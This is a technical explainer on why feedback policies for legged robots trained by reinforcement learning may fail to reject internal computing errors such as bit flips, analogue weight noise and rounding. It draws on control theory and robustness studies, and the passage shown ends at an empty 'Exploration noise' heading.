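# Why feedback policies learned by reinforcement learning may fail to reject internal hardware disturbances

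## What an internal hardware disturbance is

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what the machine should be doing, and issues commands to reduce the difference. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots work this way. Control engineers call the machine and its surroundings the *plant*. They call the whole arrangement a *closed loop* because each command changes the plant, which in turn affects the next measurement. The rule that turns measurements into commands is the *policy*. In many walking robots, the policy is now a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error.

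Closed loops are useful because they work against influences that nobody modelled in advance. If someone shoves a robot, its sensors register the lean and the next commands push back. Reducing a disturbance's effect in this way is called *disturbance rejection*. Shoves, slippery ground, extra loads and sensor noise are *environmental disturbances* because they arise outside the policy's computation. An *internal disturbance* is an error in the stored numbers or arithmetic of the physical computer that runs the policy. It also causes a movement the robot should not have made, which the sensors register. Whether the loop corrects that movement depends partly on the *injection point*, the place in the loop where the error enters.

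### The loop in one walking robot

Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot at the Italian Institute of Technology, is a convenient example because *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini et al., 2026) gives nearly every number in the robot's control loop. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles, the foot positions, the height of the nearby terrain, the velocity the operator wants and its own previous output. From these it computes thirteen numbers, one for each of the twelve joints and one for the stepping frequency.

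A joint's number *a* sets a target angle, *q*_ref = *q*_def + 0.5*a*, where *q*_def is the joint's default angle. A second, much simpler controller then turns the target into a motor torque:

τ = 300(*q*_ref − *q*) − 10*q̇*

Here *q* is the measured angle and *q̇* its rate of change. The rule acts like a spring pulling the joint toward the target, with a damper to stop it overshooting. The torque moves the leg, the foot presses on the ground, the body shifts, and the sensors measure the result. Most legged robots have this layered design. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives typical update rates of 200 to 1,000 per second for the joint controllers and 50 to 200 per second for the locomotion policy.

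The joint controller can correct for a push on the leg but not for an error in the policy's output. If a branch knocks Kyon's leg, the spring term pulls the leg back at once. If the policy's output for that joint is wrong by 0.1, the target moves by 0.05 radians (about three degrees), the torque jumps by 15 newton-metres, and the joint controller drives the leg toward the wrong angle just as it would toward the right one. Only the outer loop can correct this error, on a later pass through the same network that produced it.

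### How training shapes the policy

Such a network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called *weights*, adds them up and passes on the results, called *activations*. Training sets the weights. Gravina and colleagues trained their policy on 8,192 simulated Kyons running in parallel, in episodes of up to twenty seconds. A reward formula gave each robot points for matching the commanded velocity and deducted points for high torque, jerky commands and collisions. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then adjusted the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely, and limited how much each update could change the policy. After millions of trials, engineers freeze the weights and copy them to the robot. These networks are small by current standards. Frey and colleagues say they usually have fewer than ten million parameters.

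A simulator never matches the real machine, so engineers vary the simulator's physics from one simulated robot to the next, a practice called domain randomization. Gravina and colleagues varied ground friction between 0.4 and 1.0, each link's mass by up to ±20 percent, and the torso's mass by −5 to +10 kilograms, and added random noise to the sensor readings. *KiRAS* (2026), a training method for a small quadruped, adds a push every five seconds and delays commands by up to 15 milliseconds. The pushes in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) change a two-legged robot's velocity by up to 2.5 metres per second.

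*A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) adds disturbances closer to the computer that runs the policy. Its training offsets each joint target by up to 0.015 radians and multiplies the policy's output by noise of about one percent. However, both changes apply after the network has computed its output. None of these training recipes includes a flipped bit in a weight or a wrong activation.

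### Where computing errors come from

**Radiation.** A high-energy particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, and if the charge at a memory cell exceeds a threshold, the stored bit flips. Engineers call this a single event upset. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, point out that one particle is more likely to flip a cluster of neighbouring bits on a denser chip. About a third of strikes do so in their simulations. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits and can repair many such flips, but the commodity parts in small satellites typically lack it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, notes that even where this memory is present, it does not protect the processor's registers and cache.

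Daniels was writing about a recent case in aviation, where the controller is conventional software. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident-investigation bureau, the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, and the event probably coincided with a switchover between flight-control computers. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre, reports that around 6,000 aircraft were recalled as a result. When Daniels wrote in May 2026, the American investigation was still open and the cause was only suspected. If the suspicion is right, this was an internal disturbance in a working closed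 loop, which recovered, but not before 22 people suffered minor injuries.

How much a flipped bit matters depends on how the computer encodes the number. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into roughly 10³⁸. If the weight is stored as an 8-bit integer, a flip changes it by at least a single step and at most half the available range. Ma and Bloom therefore describe 8-bit storage as a partial defence in itself.

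**Low voltage.** A chip's power consumption grows with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a good deal of energy. The savings can matter for robots. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which the computer used over half of a quadruped's total power. But low voltage narrows the margin between a stored 0 and a stored 1, and memory bits begin to flip. It also slows the logic circuits. A signal then arrives after the clock tick it was meant to meet, called a timing violation, and the chip records a wrong result. The usual measure of severity for both kinds of error is the *bit error rate*, the fraction of stored or computed bits that flip.

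Some experimental analogue processors save energy by computing with physical quantities. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, apply the inputs as voltages, and read the sums as currents. The stored weight never exactly matches the intended one. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models this error as a random amount added to each weight. With the constants it quotes for one 64-core chip, the error's standard deviation for weights near zero is about 1.4 percent of the largest weight in a column, rising to about 12 percent for the largest weight itself.

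The conductances change after they are written. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) distinguishes *drift*, a progressive fall in conductance, from *read noise*, the random fluctuation around the resting value. The simulations in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) include both, testing networks one day after programming and applying read noise at every matrix multiplication. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, adds leakage, saturation and crosstalk between circuits. These imperfections vary between chips and with temperature, which makes it harder to train a network to tolerate them. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) warns that networks hardened against one kind of noise often do worse when the noise on the real chip differs.

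Rounding is an internal disturbance that arises because cheap, fast hardware uses few bits per number. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) rounds the policy's inputs, its weights, the activations after each hidden layer and the final output. For a signed value ranging up to *s*, a *b*-bit integer has steps of *s*/2^(*b*−1). Except at the clipped top of the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, which is *s*/256 with 8 bits and *s*/8 with 3 bits. Policies with 3-bit and sometimes 2-bit weights and activations still matched full precision on the paper's five simulated tasks. Unlike errors caused by cosmic rays, rounding is entirely predictable, so engineers can train the policy with it in place from the start.

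### Sorting errors by place and duration

A small policy with one hidden layer shows the possible places. With input *x*, weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, and a simple nonlinear function φ, it computes

*h* = φ(*W*₁*x*), *a* = *W*₂*h*

An error can enter at *x*, either set of weights, the activations *h*, or the output *a*. Many policies also have *controller state*, meaning numbers they carry from one step to the next, such as the memory of a recurrent network.

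| Place | Example | Usual source | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A sensor value loses detail on entering the network | Rounding, signal converters | Changes at every step |
| Weight | A stored bit flips; a conductance drifts | Radiation, low-voltage memory, analogue devices | Persistent until someone reloads the weight |
| Activation | One product or sum comes out wrong | Timing violations, analogue read noise | Transient, or fresh at every step |
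| Controller state | A bit flips in a recurrent memory | Radiation, or an earlier wrong activation | The error occurs once but its effect carries over |
| Output | A joint target changes after the last layer | Register flips, rounding | Transient, or fresh at every step |

Hardware engineers classify faults by cause, so a fault they call transient can still affect a robot for a long time. *AFarePart* (2025), a tool for dividing neural networks among chips, separates weight faults from activation faults but classes both as transient soft errors because neither damages the chip. In a memoryless policy, a wrong activation affects only one command, while a flipped weight bit that stays in place for a minute is used to compute 3,000 consecutive commands at Kyon's rate. In this report, a *transient fault* is an error that occurs once and is not renewed, and a *persistent fault* is one that acts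 at every step, whatever its physical cause.

The distinction is less clear when the controller keeps state, as Kyon's does. Kyon's thirteenth output sets a stepping frequency, which the software adds up over time to obtain the phase of the gait, its position in the stepping cycle. If that output is too high by 1 for a single control step, the frequency is too high by 1.25 steps per second for a fiftieth of a second, and the phase ends up 9 degrees ahead. The output error is gone by the next control step, but the phase stays 9 degrees ahead until later outputs correct it or the software resets it, which it does when the robot receives a command to stand still.

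### What standard robustness tests leave out

Researchers do test learned policies against disturbances, often severe ones. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, was tested with pulls of up to 60 newtons on a simulated torso, after training with at most 40, and with weights of up to 4 kilograms hung from the real robot's hand. The more systematic tests inject disturbances at three sites. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) disturbs the observations the policy receives, the actions it sends out, and the dynamics of the plant. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme in a benchmark of over sixty tasks. Its modules alter the true state *s* before the policy receives it, the action *a* before the robot executes it, and the physics. It can also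 corrupt the reward during learning. The scheme assumes that the policy itself correctly computes an action from the state it receives.

Work on low-precision hardware can have the same gap. Kresse and Lampert round numbers throughout their networks, but their robustness test adds noise only to the input. Their rounded policies perform as well as or better than full-precision ones under that noise. This is evidence of robustness to noisy sensors, but the test doesn't cover internal faults such as a flipped bit in a weight.

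Every internal error that matters must eventually change a command. For a policy without memory, such an error is equivalent to a disturbance of the action, because swapping the policy π for a damaged version π′ has the same effect as adding π′(*s*) − π(*s*) to its action. But this added term varies with the robot's posture, can affect several joints together, and may be far larger than one percent noise, so independent random noise on each joint is a poor sample of such errors. An adversarial test, which the benchmark of Gu and colleagues also offers, might find them if the tester allowed large enough changes, but the bit error rate alone does not determine how large. That also depends on the policy's *internal sensitivity*, the amount by which the command changes per unit of error at a given place inside the network.

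Even among the three usual sites, a policy's success at handling disturbances at one does not reliably predict its success at another. Glossop and colleagues trained four kinds of policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart and found that they generally tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. The shape of the disturbance also mattered. A brief jolt to the observations did little harm even when it was very large, but a repeating sawtooth disturbance to the observations soon brought performance close to zero.

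### Broken legs and wrong sums

The robotics literature has a large body of work on "hardware faults", but the phrase usually refers to failed joints or actuators rather than internal hardware disturbances. Gravina and colleagues say the two most common faults are a joint that locks and a motor that loses power, and their policy kept the real Kyon robot walking on flat ground after one knee motor failed. The earlier studies reviewed in *FT-WBC* (2026), which extends the subject to robots with arms, also concern failed joints and actuators.

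A dead motor changes the plant, but the network still computes the function it learned. Kyon's policy was also trained with dead motors and rewarded for continuing to walk despite them. A corrupted weight leaves the legs intact but changes the function, so any compensation must come from the damaged network. Kyon's limp is therefore good evidence about how a policy handles dead motors, but hardly any evidence about how it handles corrupted weights.

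The question is whether, among policies for the same robot and task, those that lose the least performance to environmental disturbances also lose the least to internal ones. An experimenter can measure each policy's loss under both kinds of disturbance, for instance in falls or speed errors, and compare the two rankings. Comparing rankings avoids having to decide how many flipped bits are equivalent to a push of a given number of newtons.

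## Control theory: which errors inside the loop feedback cancels

### Black's amplifier

In the 1920s the Bell telephone system sent several calls down one long-distance line at different frequencies, through a chain of vacuum-tube amplifiers. The tubes' gain, the factor by which they multiplied the signal, drifted with supply voltage, temperature and age. The tubes also distorted the signal, which made the calls interfere with one another. Both problems got worse with every amplifier in the chain. *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (Kline, 1993) recounts how Black, a Bell Labs engineer, first tried to make better tubes and failed. On 2 August 1927 he sketched a different approach, which was to build an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed and return part of its output to the input in opposition to the signal. This feedback removes the surplus gain and most of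 the distortion.

Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, gives the algebra. The tubes multiply the signal by μ, and a passive network returns a fraction β of the output to the input. If the tubes alone would add noise *n* and distortion *d* to an input signal *e*, the output with feedback is

(μ*e* + *n* + *d*) / (1 − μβ)

Black's design makes μβ a large negative number, so the denominator is large and all three terms shrink. A stronger input then restores the signal, while the noise and distortion stay small. With 40 decibels of surplus gain (a factor of 100 in amplitude), the amplifier's distortion fell from 35 to 75 decibels below the signal. Raising the tubes' supply from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 decibels for a conventional amplifier. Seventy of these amplifiers worked in a chain in a field trial at Morristown, New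 Jersey.

But feedback protected only the tubes. Black also worked out how the overall gain *A* responds to a small change in either part of the circuit:

δ*A*/*A* = [1/(1 − μβ)] · δμ/μ  and  δ*A*/*A* = [μβ/(1 − μβ)] · δβ/β

If μβ is −100, a one percent change in the tubes' gain alters the amplifier's gain by 0.01 percent. A one percent change in the feedback network alters it by 0.99 percent, almost as much as if there were no feedback. Black could accept this because he built the feedback network from passive parts, which are much steadier than tubes. His design confined the unreliable hardware to the part of the loop where feedback would correct its errors. A neural policy usually has no such division, because the same chip computes both how far the robot is from where it should be and what to do about it.

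### Four places for an error

A controller made of two stages shows what happens between these extremes. Let the first stage multiply the difference between target and measurement by *C*₁, and let the second multiply the result by *C*₂ to give the command. The plant turns the command into an output *y* by multiplying it by *P*. One trip around the loop then multiplies a signal by *L* = *P*·*C*₁·*C*₂, the *loop gain*. (Black's −μβ is the same quantity.)

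Set the target to zero and add four errors: *d*₁ at the comparison with the sensor, *d*₂ between the stages, *d*₃ at the command and *d*₄ at the plant output. Following the signal once around the loop gives

*y* = *d*₄ + *P*[*d*₃ + *C*₂(*d*₂ + *C*₁(*d*₁ − *y*))]

and collecting the terms in *y* gives

*y* = (*d*₄ + *P*·*d*₃ + *P*·*C*₂·*d*₂ + *L*·*d*₁) / (1 + *L*)

| Where the error enters | Multiplier from error to output | With *P* = 1, *C*₁ = *C*₂ = 10 |
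|---|---|---|
| Plant output | 1/(1 + *L*) | 0.01 |
| Command | *P*/(1 + *L*) | 0.01 |
| Between the stages | *P*·*C*₂/(1 + *L*) | 0.10 |
| Comparison with the sensor | *L*/(1 + *L*) | 0.99 |

Feedback divides the effect of each of these errors on the output by 101, but the rest of the chain amplifies some errors more than others. Without feedback, an error at the comparison would reach the output a hundred times larger, so dividing it by 101 only returns it to about its original size. When *L* is large, the loop divides an error by the gain between the comparison and the place where the error enters. It therefore reduces a push on a robot, which enters after all of the controller's gain, more than an error in the first stage's input, which enters before any of it. Black likewise found that the benefit for noise inside the amplifier varied with the amplification between the noise source and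 the output, and that noise from the last tube's power supply got the full reduction.

Now let *C*₁ be 1 and *C*₂ be 100. The loop gain is still 100, so the loop corrects pushes and command errors exactly as before, but an error between the stages now reaches the output at 0.99 of its size instead of 0.10. An experimenter who only pushes the plant or disturbs the command can't tell the two controllers apart. In a neural policy, the internal sensitivity of a layer corresponds to *C*₂.

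Control engineers have long warned against judging a loop by one kind of disturbance. They usually describe a simple loop by four ratios, which cover loads on the plant, sensor noise and changes of target. Bernhardsson and Åström, in the lecture slides *Requirements*, say that showing only a few of these ratios can be "strongly misleading", and Johansson, in a lecture at KTH in Stockholm, says that designing for only one is dangerous. Even the full set treats the controller as a single block, so it does not cover errors that arise between the controller's stages.

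These multipliers apply to errors of a fixed size, such as an activation that comes out too high by 0.3. A wrong stored gain instead produces an error that grows with the signal. If *C*₁, *C*₂ or *P* is one percent too high, the response to a target changes by only 0.01 percent, as with Black's tubes. A linear loop with high gain should therefore tolerate a weight that is a few percent off in either stage, as on an analogue chip, but flipped bits often cause much larger changes.

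In practice, *P*, *C*₁ and *C*₂ vary with frequency. Loop gain is usually high for slow changes and low for fast ones, so an error that comes and goes faster than the loop can respond passes through almost uncorrected. Many controllers also aren't simple chains. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (Li, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and adjusts it by comparing predicted with actual measurements. The paper is about the brain, not faulty chips, but the same adjustment would also work against an error in the stored estimate.

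### Integral action

A loop gain of 100 still leaves one percent of a constant push at the plant output uncorrected. To remove the rest, engineers make the controller add up the error over time:

*u* = *k*ₚ*e* + *k*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*

Here *u* is the command and *e* is the difference between target and measurement. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a short proof that integral feedback removes the error completely if the loop settles. Suppose *u* and *e* both settle to constant values. The integral must then have stopped changing, which is possible only if *e* is zero. The proof also holds for nonlinear plants. In the book's example, control without the integral left an error of 50 percent at a gain of 1 and 17 percent at a gain of 5, and the loop became unstable at a gain of 8. Adding the integral eliminated the error at a gain of 1.

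The proof applies to the integrator's input, which may differ from the true error *e*. If a fault adds a constant *b* to that input, the integrator's output stops changing when *e* + *b* = 0. The loop then settles at *e* = −*b*, and raising the gain does not reduce this error. In the same way, a thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too high keeps a room two degrees too cold.

The effect of a constant error between the two stages therefore depends on which stage contains the integrator. If the first stage contains it, the error enters after the integrator and the loop removes the error entirely. If the second stage contains it and *C*₁ = 10, the error enters before the integrator and a tenth of the error remains at the output forever. Boyd makes a related point in *Integral action* about plants that integrate by themselves, as a motor does when it turns voltage into shaft speed. A loop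 with such a plant removes constant disturbances at the plant's output, but the controller needs its own integrator to remove them at the plant's input as well.

Kyon's joint controller has no integral term, so a constant load of 15 newton-metres on a joint leaves the leg 0.05 radians from its target angle unless the policy shifts the target to compensate. A policy that carries no information from one step to the next cannot keep a running sum of the error. Kyon's policy receives its own previous output and could in principle use it to keep such a sum.

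### The internal model principle

Integral action is the simplest case of the *internal model principle*. To cancel a lasting disturbance completely, and to keep doing so when the plant changes slightly, a controller must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. Once the disturbance is fully cancelled, the error is zero, but the controller must still produce a command that opposes the disturbance, so it has to generate that command internally.

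An integrator with zero input holds its value, so it can generate any constant. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes it as the internal model θ̇ = 0. An oscillator can exactly cancel a sine wave, which an integrator can't do. *Event Disturbance Rejection* (Cecconi, Bin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant *ẋ* = −*x* + *w* − *u*, where *w* is a sinusoidal disturbance. The controller contains an oscillator with the same frequency as *w*, driven by *x*. When *x* reaches zero, the oscillator keeps running without input, and its output *u* matches *w*.

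Wonham (2018) states the internal model principle as follows. Perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives small changes in the system requires both error feedback and an internal model. For linear systems, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) show in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* that a stabilizing controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a suitable internal model.

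Hardware faults can violate the conditions under which feedback cancels a disturbance. The closed loop must be stable, and the designer must know what kind of signal the disturbance is, such as a constant or a sine wave of known frequency. The controller must also be able to work out the true error from its measurements, a requirement that *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) calls readability. A constant fault on the sensor side violates readability because the controller can't distinguish a wrong reading from a displaced plant. A corrupted weight violates the requirement for a known kind of signal because the error it causes depends on the robot's posture and on the commands the policy has already issued.

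Paunonen and Pohjolainen's theorem also guarantees robustness only to changes outside the controller. It allows changes to the plant and to how outside signals enter the loop, but assumes the controller's parameters stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a controller that computes incorrectly.

Partial cancellation may be enough for a robot that only has to stay upright. When Cecconi and colleagues mismatched the parameters of the internal model in a simulated nonlinear system, a residual error remained, but the controller still prevented the spikes it was meant to suppress. A high-gain loop with no internal model can also reduce the effect of a constant push a hundredfold.

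### Estimating which bit errors a loop tolerates

Askerdal, Gäfvert and colleagues (2003), in *Analyzing the Impact of Data Errors in Safety-Critical Control Systems*, used control theory to predict how bit errors affect a car's brake controller. The controller adjusts the braking force 100 times a second to hold the wheel's slip at a target value. Slip is the relative speed between wheel and road, scaled so that 0 means free rolling. Between steps, the controller stores an integrator's sum and an observer state, which estimates something the sensors can't measure. The researchers modeled a computing error as an amount added to the command or to either stored value. They counted it as a failure if slip strayed from its target by more than 0.01.

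They first calculated how slip would move over time after a single error of size 1 at each place. In a linear loop an error of size *m* produces the same curve *m* times as high, so the height of the peak, *H*, contains all the information needed. The controller uses 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 23 bits after the binary point, which means that flipping bit *n* changes a number by 2^(*n*−23). The loop therefore tolerates a one-off flip if

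*n* < 23 + log₂(0.01/*H*)

| Where the error enters | Peak slip per unit of error, *H* | Highest tolerated bit (of 0 to 31) | Size of that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.00248 | 25 | 4 |
| Observer state | 0.307 | 18 | 0.031 |
| Integrator's sum | 0.766 | 16 | 0.0078 |

An error in the integrator's sum moves the slip about 300 times as far as an equal error in the command. This is because a wrong stored number affects many steps, compared with one for a wrong command, and because this controller multiplies its stored numbers by about 64 and 95 when computing the command. If all 32 bits were equally likely to flip, the loop would tolerate 81 percent of flips in the command and 53 percent of flips in the integrator's sum. These percentages are specific to this implementation, because a designer can change *H* for a stored number by rescaling it.

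Slip returned to normal about 0.4 seconds, or 40 control steps, after a one-off error. A larger error increases the slip but not the recovery time. Errors more than 0.4 seconds apart therefore don't accumulate, but more frequent errors can. Errors in the command and the observer state were most damaging at a rate of 3.7 per second.

The integrator removed a constant error in the command or the observer state, again within 0.4 seconds, but it never recovered from a constant error in the calculation of its own sum. At each step the sum changes by 0.1237 times the slip error, so if a fault adds η every time, the sum stops changing only when the slip is off by η/0.1237, or about 8η. With η = 1, the slip is off by 0.048 after two steps, nearly five times the limit. Any outside correction would have to begin within 0.02 seconds.

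Bit-flip experiments on real controller code had already shown that many errors do little harm, and this analysis explains why. It needs only equations, so engineers can use it before building anything. But it depends on those equations staying linear and the controller's constants staying correct.

### Why a one-off error fades, and when it does not

Imagine two copies of a linear loop with the same starting state, targets and pushes. Corrupt one stored number in the second copy, once. From then on both copies follow the same equations, and the targets and pushes cancel when one subtracts one copy from the other. The difference δ between their states obeys

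δ(*k* + 1) = Φδ(*k*)

where the matrix Φ describes one step of the whole loop, plant and controller together. A loop is stable when all the eigenvalues of Φ, the factors by which its natural patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step, are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Repeated multiplication then shrinks δ toward zero. A pattern with a factor of 0.9 falls to about 1.5 percent of its starting size in 40 steps. The injection point affects how large the disturbance gets, but not whether it eventually fades. Even a one-off error in an integrator's sum disappears.

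Real actuators have limits, though, and a large error can push them that far. While a motor or brake is at its limit, changes in the command have no effect and the loop is effectively open. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise control on a hill so steep that the throttle saturates. The car reaches the hill at 5 seconds and regains its set speed at 25, but by then the integrator has accumulated so much error that the throttle stays fully open, an effect called *integrator windup*. The car overshoots and settles only at 40 seconds.

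A flipped bit can wind up an integrator in a single step. In the brake controller, flipping bit 30 of a small positive sum adds 128 to it. The linear analysis then predicts a slip of 98, but slip can't exceed 1, the value for a fully locked wheel, so in a real car the brakes would go to their limit and stay there. The sum can fall by at most 0.1237 per step, so without extra protection it would take more than ten seconds to unwind, and by then most cars would have skidded to a stop. The usual remedy, *anti-windup*, feeds the difference between the requested and the achievable command back into the integrator. Designers added it for steep hills and similar overloads, but it should also clear a corrupted sum, because the correction depends only on the oversized command, not its cause.

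Saturation is more dangerous when the plant is unstable by itself, as an upright robot is. A crude model of toppling is *ẋ* = *x* + *u*, in which the robot falls faster the further it leans. The command *u* = −2*x* turns this into *ẋ* = −*x*, so in the linear model every lean dies away. But if *u* is limited to between −1 and 1, even the strongest correction from a lean of 1.1 leaves *ẋ* = 0.1, and the lean keeps growing. A single wrong command that carries the robot past *x* = 1 therefore makes it fall, even if the controller computes every later command correctly.

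Corrupted memory undermines the argument from the start, because the two copies no longer follow the same equations. Suppose a flipped sign bit changes *C*₁ from 10 to −10 in the two-stage example. The loop gain becomes −100, and the formula for the response to a target, *L*/(1 + *L*), gives 1.01, which is close to the ideal value of 1 but valid only if the loop settles. If the plant responds with a slight lag, *ẏ* = −*y* + *u*, and the target is zero, the healthy loop obeys *ẏ* = −101*y*. The damaged loop obeys *ẏ* = 99*y*, so even the smallest deviation grows exponentially.

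The brake controller has a similar weak point, a stored constant of exactly 1 that multiplies the integrator's sum to carry it from one step to the next. In this number format, 1 is a single set bit. Flipping that bit changes the constant to 0, so the controller discards the sum at every step and loses its integral action. Flipping the next higher bit instead changes the constant to 3, so the controller triples the sum a hundred times a second.

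Askerdal and colleagues did not analyze errors in the stored constants, because such errors change the loop itself. They referred readers to robust control theory instead. The omission was small for a controller with ten nonzero constants and two stored variables, but it is larger for a neural policy, whose constants are its weights. There may be millions of weights, and they take up most of the policy's memory.

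## Theory of learned policies: why reward does not limit internal sensitivity

Reinforcement learning selects a policy's weights by the reward they produce. A hypothetical robot with one variable shows that a high reward does not require low internal sensitivity, so training alone does not guarantee that a policy is protected against errors in its own computation.

### A one-variable robot

Let *x* be the robot's distance from where it should be. At each step the policy issues a command *u*, the environment adds a random push *w*, and the distance becomes

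*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *w*

The policy is

*u* = −*kx* + *g*ε

Here *k* is the feedback gain, ε is a random error somewhere inside the policy's computation, and *g* is the internal sensitivity. Suppose pushes and internal errors are independent from step to step, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_ε. Each step multiplies the old variance of *x* by (1 − *k*)² and adds σ_w² + *g*²σ_ε². In the long run the two effects balance, and the variance settles at

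(σ_w² + *g*²σ_ε²) / (1 − (1 − *k*)²)

Let *k* be 0.5, the best gain if the reward deducts *x*² + 2*u*² at each step. Let both standard deviations be 0.1.

| Internal sensitivity *g* | Variance of *x*, pushes only | Variance of *x*, pushes and internal errors | Resting error from a constant internal offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 1.35 | 2 |

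On a computer that makes no errors, all three policies earn the same reward, because ε is zero and *g* has no effect. An experimenter who pushes the robot can work out *k* from how quickly it returns, but not *g*. The last column describes a persistent fault, where ε always equals *b*. The robot then stops moving only when −*kx* + *gb* = 0, at a distance *gb*/*k* from its target.

Reward does depend on *g* if internal errors occur during training, which is the reason to inject faults during training. But policies are usually trained on computers that make almost no such errors.

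### Two networks with the same commands

A real network has no separate setting for *g*, but it has an equivalent freedom. Take the two-layer policy *a* = *W*₂φ(*W*₁*x*) and let φ be the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number *c*,

*W*₂·relu(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂/*c*)·relu(*cW*₁*x*)

The two sides are networks with different weights that issue the same command for every input. Robots running them would behave identically, so any reward based on behaviour would be the same for both. But if an error *n* enters the hidden activations, the first network's command changes by *W*₂*n* and the second's by *W*₂*n*/*c*. With *c* = 0.1, the second is ten times as sensitive.

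The value of *c* at the end of training depends largely on the random initial weights. Reward does not change with *c*, so small gradient steps leave the difference between the two layers' total squared weights almost unchanged. Some training methods also penalize large weights, which pushes the layers toward equal size, whether or not that suits the hardware's errors.

Rescaling does not change the effect of errors that are proportional to the weights. If corresponding weights in the two networks are wrong by the same percentage, both networks issue the same wrong commands. The same holds for flipped bits in an integer format whose range is set by each layer's largest weight. The choice of *c* matters for errors of a fixed size, such as electrical noise of a given voltage on an activation, or a flipped bit in a value stored with a fixed number of binary places. If the fixed-size errors are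 in the weights, a larger *c* reduces the effect of errors in the first layer and increases the effect of errors in the second.

Designers of digital filters have the same freedom. A filter can store its memory in many scaled or mixed forms that give identical outputs in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors affect the output more in some forms than in others. Engineers therefore calculate how much rounding noise each form, or *realization*, passes to the output and choose one that passes little, a step that reward-based training lacks.

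The identity fails for tanh, another common activation function, because tanh flattens out for large inputs. A different construction works for any activation function. It adds two hidden units to the policy, with identical input weights and with output weights of +*a* and −*a*. Their contributions cancel, so the command is unchanged, but independent errors of standard deviation σ in the two units add an error of standard deviation √2·*a*σ to the command. Since *a* can be any size, a policy that behaves well without internal errors can be arbitrarily sensitive to them.

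### Do trained policies differ?

Whether training actually produces such differences is an empirical question. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared walking policies for a simulated humanoid that all earned about 6,000 points. The policies shared one architecture, with about 167,000 weights, but came from three training methods:

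- Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is a close predecessor of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that trained Kyon's policy.
- An *evolution strategy* makes many copies of one policy, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and moves the original toward the copies that did well.
- A genetic algorithm keeps the best noisy copies and discards the rest.

Lehman and colleagues took ten policies from each method, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights 1,000 times per policy, and compared the median reward with that of the original policy. Policies from the evolution strategy kept a significantly larger share of their reward than the others, because the method maximizes the average reward of noisy copies of a policy, and weights that work only at their exact values score badly on that average. TRPO does not add noise to the weights during training, yet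 its policies tolerated noise better than those of the genetic algorithm. The researchers left that result for future work to explain.

Noise of a fixed size is a poor measure of a policy's tolerance, because rescaling the network's layers can change the result. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, avoided most of this problem by making the noise in each layer proportional to the layer's overall size. They increased the noise until half the damaged policies no longer solved their task. Policies from an evolution strategy tolerated more noise than policies from PPO in every setting they compared, which included small control problems, such as balancing a pole, and navigation on a grid. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reinforcement learning methods earned more reward than the evolution strategy. Nisioti and colleagues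 suggest that the best solutions there need finely tuned weights, so greater tolerance may sometimes come with lower performance.

Evolution strategies do not always have the advantage. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested video-game policies by adding noise to the convolutional layers, which process the image. It found no clear overall trend, and two methods that follow the gradient of reward held up relatively well. Policies that earn equal reward can evidently differ greatly in tolerance, but which training method does best depends on the task. None of the three studies compared tolerance of weight noise with tolerance of pushes or other environmental disturbances. Lehman and colleagues thought the two might go together, but left the question for future research.

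### Exploration noise

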